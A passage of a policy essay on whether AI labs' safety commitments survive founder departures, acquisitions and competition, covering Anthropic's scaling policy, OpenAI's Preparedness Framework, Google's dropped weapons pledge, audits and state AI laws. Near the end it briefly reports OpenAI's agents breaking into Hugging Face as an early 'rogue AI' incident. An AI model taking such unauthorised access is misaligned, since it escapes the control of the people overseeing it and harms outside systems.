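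The results are consistent with each other if investors are fairly good at choosing which founders to replace, whereas founders' deaths are unrelated to how good they are. But Ewens and Marx's result is partly a reason to worry about safety commitments, because they measured the kind of performance investors want, and a new chief executive could improve it by releasing models sooner. The founder investors most want to replace may be the one keeping an expensive safety commitment.

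### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. They said they would build safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets or commercial products. Gross, the first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, after SSI had reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Sutskever replaced him.

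SSI has prospered since. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it has raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest and to supply chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI kept its original aim after Gross left, but that is weak evidence that it would do so if Sutskever left, because the investors were always backing him.

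Ilya Sutskever's own view may have changed. He once said that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) might not release a product until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and more controllable, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in letting the public see powerful AI, because people find it hard to imagine without seeing it. By late August 2026 one of SSI's investors was saying that its first model would appear within days, but it is unclear whether SSI has released it.

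Sutskever's reason concerns the danger, so an early release need not mean that the commitment has failed. But some investors were also thought to be pressing him for a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced him, and SSI has not appointed anyone independent to find out.

### Thinking Machines

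Murati started Thinking Machines with five co-founders, and within eighteen months of the public announcement four of them had left.

| Co-founder | Departure | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Late 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026; disputed dismissal | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026, after months of illness | OpenAI |
| John Schulman | None reported | |

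Zoph's case shows how hard it can be to tell a dismissal from a resignation. According to what OpenAI's Fidji Simo told her staff, Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and Murati fired him that Wednesday. Murati reportedly gave her own staff a different reason, which OpenAI did not accept.

Ramesh (2026) reported Weng's departure in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*. Her departure may matter most for safety, because she had been OpenAI's vice president for safety. Of the other four, only Schulman had held a comparable post, as head of alignment research at OpenAI, and he has apparently stayed.

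There is little sign that these people left over safety disputes. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Younger labs also have fewer chips for research, and their shares are a riskier form of pay. According to LatestLY, Murati attributed the turnover to the compressed pace of building a frontier lab.

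The company has kept going without them. It released its first model for broad use in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). In November, according to a Russian report by Стаценко, it was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion, although a third of its team had left (*Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

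When the talks became public, Nvidia was expected to provide about half of the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Both labs would then get much of their funding from a company that also makes the chips they need, and a founder's votes are of limited use against such a supplier.

Neither Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence nor Murati's Thinking Machines Lab was among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published a safety framework. Neither has a mission guardian, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on what they believe about Sutskever and Murati.

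### Is founder control worth the risk?

Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati's 2025 funding round gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one, enough to outvote them all together. Palazzolo wrote in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that she could block a sale of the company or the dismissal of an executive. The founding team's shares also carried 100 times the normal votes.

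Investors usually gain board seats with each funding round and can eventually outnumber everyone else. Greg Sands, an investor interviewed for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), called Murati's terms a "governance innovation" because they prevent this. A founder who can outvote the rest of the board could hold back a dangerous model even if every other director wanted to sell it.

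The founder could also release a model that every other director thought dangerous. Nnamdi Okike, another investor, told Garfinkle that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board". The directors can argue with her or resign, but they can't stop her. Founder control makes the best outcome more likely if the founder is careful and the worst more likely if she isn't, and outsiders have to guess whether she is.

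Murati made much the same point in June 2026, when she said that the character of leaders matters but that people pay less attention to "institutional design", according to CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI governance*. She also warned that well-intentioned organisations can drift without enough oversight. She is right, but the terms she negotiated are hard to reconcile with that view. In 2023 she and Sutskever supplied the evidence that OpenAI's board used against its chief executive. If a senior colleague gave Murati's board similar evidence against her, the board could not act on it without her agreement.

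She could fairly reply that OpenAI's board handled its attempt badly and that guardians have drawbacks. Jesse Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of Anthropic's Trust or its directors could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. That is a good reason to design the check carefully but a weaker reason to have none, because some decisions about powerful AI ought to be slower.

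Founder control may also protect less than it seems to. One investor told Garfinkle that backers might accept Murati's terms because, if things went badly, a company such as Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two to hire the team, and the backers would get their money back. But the buyer in such an acqui-hire would take on the team without the company's promises. The terms may not last, either, since investors in later rounds can insist on an ordinary board if results are mediocre.

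### Preparing for a founder's departure

The simplest way to reduce dependence on any one founder is to share control among several. Anthropic's seven founders hold one block of votes together, so how they use it isn't decided by one of them leaving or changing their mind. Mowshowitz expects them to largely keep running the company indefinitely. Sharing control works less well when the founders think alike, and it can't replace outside review.

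Labs can also plan for succession. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have guidelines on replacing their chief executive, including in an emergency, but private labs have no such duty. A useful plan would name the person who decides on releases if the founder falls ill, and that person should already have taken part in a few of these decisions. The founders should also write down what they meant by their vaguer promises, with examples of what would break them. SSI had an easy succession in 2025 because its most famous founder was available to take over from Gross, but it could not count on being that lucky again.

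Investment funds often use a key-person clause. If named managers stop working on the fund, it can't make new investments until its investors approve replacements or agree to carry on. A lab could adopt a similar clause naming its chief executive and its head of safety. If either left, the lab would suspend the release of more powerful models until somebody independent had approved a successor. Staff would then know that driving out the head of safety would delay the next launch.

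Such a clause needs a suitable body to give the approval. Anthropic could ask its Trust, and OpenAI could ask the Safety and Security Committee. SSI and Thinking Machines would first have to create one. If they copied the usual clause from investment funds instead, the decision would go to their investors when the founder left.

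## Do commitments weaken even when nobody leaves and nothing is sold?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. All seven founders were still there, so a key-person clause would not have prevented the change. Nobody had bought the company, and its stock market listing was nine months away.

DeepMind lost its ethics board after a sale, and OpenAI lifted its cap on profits in a restructuring. But if labs rewrite their promises just as often when the same people stay in charge, something other than a change of control must be the main cause of weakened commitments. There are too few labs to calculate reliable rates, but anyone can compare the old and new clauses in written policies.

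### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more harm a model could do, the stricter the measures Anthropic had to have ready before training or releasing it. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (Anthropic, 2023). It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

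Anthropic also wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk. It expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, the company called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

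| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures, or pause training if security is inadequate | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Rivals take more risk | No excuse for Anthropic to do the same | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic "cannot commit" to its industry-wide standards unilaterally |
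| Preparing for the next level of danger | Define the next level's tests before training models at the current one | Reconsider the thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | No fixed list of controls; make a strong argument for safety |

Anthropic made some of these changes in small steps. In October 2024 it admitted several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities from some tests. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Among other changes, it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels.

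The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little. This argument addresses the danger itself and may be right. But eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard, and that timing gives some reason for suspicion.

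### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

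Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it is about to build a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most and when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

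The employee who led the rewrite, and had pushed for it for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise to pause was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The 2023 text did allow revisions, but the claim that Anthropic had always given the warning about rivals is generous, because the 2025 version of that warning is much broader than the 2023 exception for a rogue state.

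A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and objected that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on other companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called version 3 the policy's most significant update yet.

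Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did not say that the danger had shrunk or that it had found a better safeguard than pausing, so the pause commitment did not survive. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but it could have made that argument in 2023, when people joined the company and praised it partly because of the pause commitment. It deserves some credit for changing the policy openly and in advance rather than ignoring it when it applied.

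The rewrite also made the policy stricter in some ways. Anthropic (2026) presented it partly as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must sometimes have outside experts review it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees a direct say they otherwise lack over some risky decisions. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could take this power away without their approval.

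Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April | Says Anthropic may also pause in situations the policy doesn't list | Clarified |
| 3.2, April | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; shows unredacted reports to at least 200 staff, not everyone with regular clearance; requires disclosure of redactions | Mostly loosened |

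The May threshold covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far worse ones. But to meet the new threshold, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, rather than just give a team significant help as before.

The July change could matter more. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model has not crossed the research threshold if AI tools only keep overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. But the same threshold triggers the compulsory outside review and the main promises to delay, so narrowing its definition made those commitments apply less often.

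### OpenAI's rule for dangerous models

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". That version required OpenAI to stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It requires OpenAI to have safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability in one of these fields. OpenAI must stop developing a "critical" model until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

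In the same update, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in the equivalent clause of Anthropic's policy of the following month, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

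OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as political manipulation, under the framework. The update loosened the rules overall, because the provision on rivals and the removal of persuasion are definite, while the stronger requirements depend on OpenAI's own judgment of what is sufficient.

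The rule on critical models got its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing Astra.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)) |
| 18 August | Announced stronger monitoring and security (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*) |
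| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra its first critical model (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*) |

OpenAI had paused that training run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI then declared Astra critical without first updating the framework. The group said OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written down beforehand. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, and in September the current version was 17 months old.

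OpenAI could answer that it specified safeguards for Astra, but outside the framework. The rule's wording arguably allows that, but its purpose was surely to make OpenAI settle the standard before it had a valuable model waiting for release. On balance, OpenAI kept the rule loosely, and gave something up to do so.

OpenAI has continued to revise its approach since. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that the company is working on a framework to codify this. Such a framework would be stricter than the old rule, which applied mainly to models that had already crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards from research to release, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has finished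 a new Preparedness Framework.

Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about who is left to apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### A narrower document beside the old one

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document of May 2026, shows how a company can create a weaker commitment without touching the stronger one. The differences that Not For Private Gain found go beyond the missing duty to stop:

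| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches critical capability | Stop further development | No such duty |
| Outside testing | Work with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the risk | A named internal group, the Safety Advisory Group | Does not give the group this responsibility |
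| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

Lawyers naturally promise as little as they can in a document that carries penalties. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, so OpenAI has not formally loosened anything. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the differences show which promises OpenAI is willing to stand behind. The Hugging Face incident, which began in internal testing, makes the last row of the table look especially weak.

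### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In them, it listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

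In February 2025 Google removed the list. The new principles call for human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This clearly loosened the commitment, because the old principles ruled out certain products altogether and the new ones call for weighing benefits against risks. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned its red lines, and said this showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law.

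Sundar Pichai ran Google both when the company made the pledge and when it dropped it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their executive jobs in 2019 but still held a majority of the votes. On the day Google dropped the pledge, Google DeepMind also updated its safety framework and warned that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

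### The common reason

All three companies cited competition, and each now has a policy that makes some safety measures depend on what rivals do. Competition can therefore weaken a commitment without a change of control, and it can weaken several labs' commitments within about a year of each other.

OpenAI is the least convincing example of a stable lab. Altman was in charge throughout, but by April 2025 the company had lost many of its senior safety staff and was restructuring. Anthropic is the best example, though it too was raising huge sums from investors.

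These documents are also the easiest kind of commitment to change, since changing them takes at most the approval of management or a friendly board. They are therefore weaker evidence about commitments built into a company's ownership. OpenAI's directors could revise the Preparedness Framework without outside approval, but they could not remove the cap on profits until two attorneys general let the restructuring proceed.

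### Promises that cost something

Labs have kept some demanding promises under the same competitive pressure. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safety level, it applied that level, as its policy required. It had estimated that meeting the security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees. In February 2026, it kept a promise from a few months earlier by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It did so even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required a report.

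That same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its products. Within a few days, Anthropic had given up one commitment because of competition and kept another despite serious consequences. The promise it kept was about something a customer was already asking for, and staff and the public could easily see whether Anthropic gave way. The promise to pause applied to a future situation that few outsiders would recognise when it came.

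*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a substantial burden for a company that is always short of chips, but OpenAI took it on after a serious incident, when doing nothing would also have hurt the company.

### What audits can measure

Several groups have tried to check systematically whether companies keep their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

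The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework on METR's list. Publishing a framework is a low bar, and the ones assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk.

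The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling superhuman AI. A panel of independent experts then graded the companies.

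| Company | Grade | Score (an A is worth 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

Auditors mostly rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them, and they usually score silence as failure. This is unfair to companies that do good work without publicising it, especially on security, where they have sensible reasons to keep their defences secret. The eleven companies that scored zero for protecting model weights may have protected them without saying how. Scoring silence as failure does give companies a reason to disclose more. But auditors can also give credit for a practice that has lapsed, as probably happened with Inflection's safety team.

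The audits are weakest at tracking change over time. OpenAI earned the highest score on the White House commitments, based on evidence through the end of 2024, the year it dissolved two safety teams. Experts ranked Anthropic first in December 2025, when it still promised to pause, but it withdrew that promise less than three months later.

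## Can the law make a promise outlive the people who made it?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was company policy, and nobody outside the company had a legal right to stop the change. Founders can make a promise firmer by putting it into a legal form that binds their successors. How well this works depends on who owes the duty, who can enforce it, who can remove it and whether it passes to a buyer.

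| Legal form | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | Who can remove it | Does it pass to a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | Directors, to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Usually the board and a majority of votes | It stays if someone buys the shares, but a merger into an ordinary company ends it |
| Charitable nonprofit | Directors, to the charitable purpose | Mainly the state attorney general | Often a court must agree | No, but the charity must keep the proceeds for its purpose |
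| Purpose trust | Trustees | Someone the trust document names or a court appoints | Whoever the trust document allows | No |
| Private contract | The parties | The parties, and sometimes outsiders they meant to benefit | The parties, by agreement | Yes in a merger; in an asset sale, usually only if the buyer accepts it |
| Public promise | Usually nobody | Officials or investors, if it misled people | Whoever made it | No |

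### Suing a public benefit corporation

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* rules, the directors of a PBC have to weigh the public interest against profit, but they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Someone harmed by an unsafe model might sue the company for the injury, but couldn't sue the directors for weighing those interests badly.

Only shareholders can do that. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. A listing can therefore greatly reduce the stake they need. Before Anthropic listed, a 2% stake would have cost billions of dollars. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would now be enough, which a medium-sized charity could afford. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it would cost $25 billion at the valuation it was seeking in December.

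The shareholders would still probably lose. The directors have done their duty if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A board that read the safety team's warnings, discussed them and released the model anyway would have a good defence.

Until July 2020, a PBC needed a two-thirds vote of its shareholders to become an ordinary company, and objectors could have a court set a fair price for their shares. Delaware then abolished both protections, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Approval by the board and a simple majority of the votes is now usually enough. The same amendments also made it easier to become a PBC, so they probably helped the form spread.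 Founders who want the purpose to last should write a higher threshold into the charter.

### Charities and purpose trusts

A charity usually exists to benefit the public, so the state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if its directors neglect its purpose. An attorney general can also demand documents, challenge a sale, and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused money. California requires a charity to notify the state's attorney general before selling nearly all its assets. OpenAI had to bargain with two states over its restructuring because their attorneys general had such powers.

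These powers last long after a charity's founders have gone, but their use depends heavily on one official's time and interest. Attorneys general have many other cases, and they will find it easier to prove that directors sold an asset too cheaply than that they misjudged a safety question. Very few other people can sue if an attorney general decides not to.

Delaware law doesn't let a nonprofit corporation merge with a public benefit corporation, so a charity can't be absorbed into a business that way. It can still sell what it owns, but if it sold its AI lab for a fair price, it would have a lot of money and no further say over the lab's models.

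A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, so English courts traditionally refused to uphold most non-charitable ones. Delaware allows them and lets the trust document name someone to enforce the trust. The trust can continue indefinitely as new trustees replace old ones, so it suits a promise that founders want to outlive them.

The difficulty is choosing who can enforce the promise. The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's Trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Because the trustees may need to resist both, either might sue them for being too strict but would have little reason to sue if they were too timid.

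### Contracts and public promises

A contract can bind a company long after the people who signed it have left. But the parties can agree to change or cancel it at any time, so it lasts only as long as the other side wants to keep it. The agreement between DeepMind's founders and Google was vulnerable to this because the founders became Google's employees. OpenAI's agreement with California is more durable because the other party is a public official, whom investors can't buy out.

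A public promise usually creates no legal duty. Consumer protection officials can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But a company that meant its promise in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 has not obviously deceived anyone. In comments on a draft of California's report on AI policy, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an advocacy group, warned that companies' willingness to keep voluntary commitments may change with their business incentives. It cited a report that Google had broken its 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new models.

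In autumn 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it leaves questions unanswered. If a signatory is sold, its new owner will be as free to drop this commitment as earlier voluntary promises.

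### What a buyer takes on

Suppose a lab signs a contract that lets university researchers test every new model before release, and a larger company then considers buying the lab.

If the two companies merge, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of both, including the testing contract. If the larger company buys the lab's shares instead, the lab still exists and has to honour the contract. The researchers keep their right in both cases, though the new owner may offer the university money to give it up.

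In an asset sale, the buyer picks what it wants. It can take the models and the computers but leave the testing contract with the old company, which may then close. American courts generally make exceptions if:

- the buyer agreed to take on the obligation;
- the sale was really a merger in disguise;
- the buyer is just the old company under a new name;
- the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

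These exceptions mostly help people the old company had injured or owed money. A court might be less willing to apply them to a promise about models nobody has built yet.

If the larger company hires the lab's staff and licenses its technology, it takes on none of the lab's obligations unless it agrees to. The university still has its contract with the old lab, but the old lab has no new models to test, so it isn't in breach. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection had merged, but only for the purposes of competition law, so the finding didn't make Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promises.

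Even a merger carries over only duties that were legally binding in the first place, which a voluntary safety policy is not.

### Laws for whoever trains the model

Legislators can put the duty on whoever develops the model, so that no one has to trace a promise from one company to the next. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework.

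New York passed a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in December 2025 and amended it the following March. It uses the same thresholds. Illinois has since enacted its own law. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined that year, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

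| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Signatories must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
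| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum European penalty is €1.5 billion. The American penalties are too small to deter a leading lab by themselves, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's legislators also reduced theirs, from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

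These laws still apply after most changes of ownership. A small lab may face stricter duties once a large company buys it. If the company only hires the lab's researchers, it still needs a framework for the powerful models they train next. But the American laws define a developer as someone who has trained a model or started to, so a company that buys a finished model and only runs it may not be covered.

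New York's law also gives officials some warning of ownership changes by requiring large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, and to renew it whenever ownership of a model is transferred or the information changes materially. A licence doesn't transfer ownership, so a deal like Inflection's might not require a new filing. The filing requirement also doesn't oblige a new owner to keep the old safety framework.

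Both states require a lab to follow its current framework, whoever wrote it. A new owner can replace a strict framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Some company will always owe a duty under these laws, but that company decides most of what the duty requires. A lab in Europe has less freedom, because leaving the Code of Practice would not release it from the AI Act.

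Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the California Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

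### When a promise can bring a penalty

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. The clearest example so far is OpenAI's legal compliance document, which omits the duty to stop developing critical models. A company can satisfy much of SB 53 with general statements, because the law only requires it to describe its approach to each subject. It is hard to tell how much the law has led companies to promise less, because nobody knows what they would have published without it, and competition was already pushing them to loosen their policies.

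New York requires more detail, which should help, especially since its financial regulator can write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California is still undecided on how detailed the frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this among the choices the state faces in carrying out its law.

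A short promise backed by a penalty may still be worth more than a long one the company can ignore. SB 53 might even cover the longer promises, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document. If a lab advertised a duty to stop and secretly ignored it, the attorney general could argue that the lab had misled the public. The lab would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

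Legislators could remove much of the incentive for labs to promise less by setting a minimum standard, because a lab would then gain nothing by writing a framework that fell below it.

### Should regulation come first?

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, spent much of his career judging disputes about company boards, yet he puts regulation ahead of company design. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) argues that the history of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol should warn society against trusting the developers of a new technology. Strine compares business to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive.

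The comparison fits AI labs well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cited competition when they loosened their policies. A trust or a special class of shares can restrain only the lab that adopts it, while a rule that applies to every lab removes much of that excuse for loosening them. Some current and former OpenAI employees agree. In a 2024 open letter quoted by the California Assembly, they wrote that they did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

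Strine would also make companies strictly liable at first for harm their AI causes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. If the company responsible could not pay, liability would move up the chain of owners until it reached one that could. A buyer would then gain little by keeping a risky lab in a poorly funded subsidiary, and would have reason to ask about the lab's safety work before the sale.

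Critics of relying on regulation can reply that it is slow. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. A company's board could have closed a similar gap in its own policy within days.

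Companies can also weaken a law before it passes. Strine concedes that corporate money has too much influence on American politics, and says some technology companies publicly support ethical standards while undermining effective regulation. Experts also move between policy work and the labs. Dean Ball and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee, both worked on *Trust but Verify* and have since joined labs that SB 53 regulates, Ball at OpenAI and Cuéllar at Anthropic. Their moves don't discredit their work, but states are short of experts.

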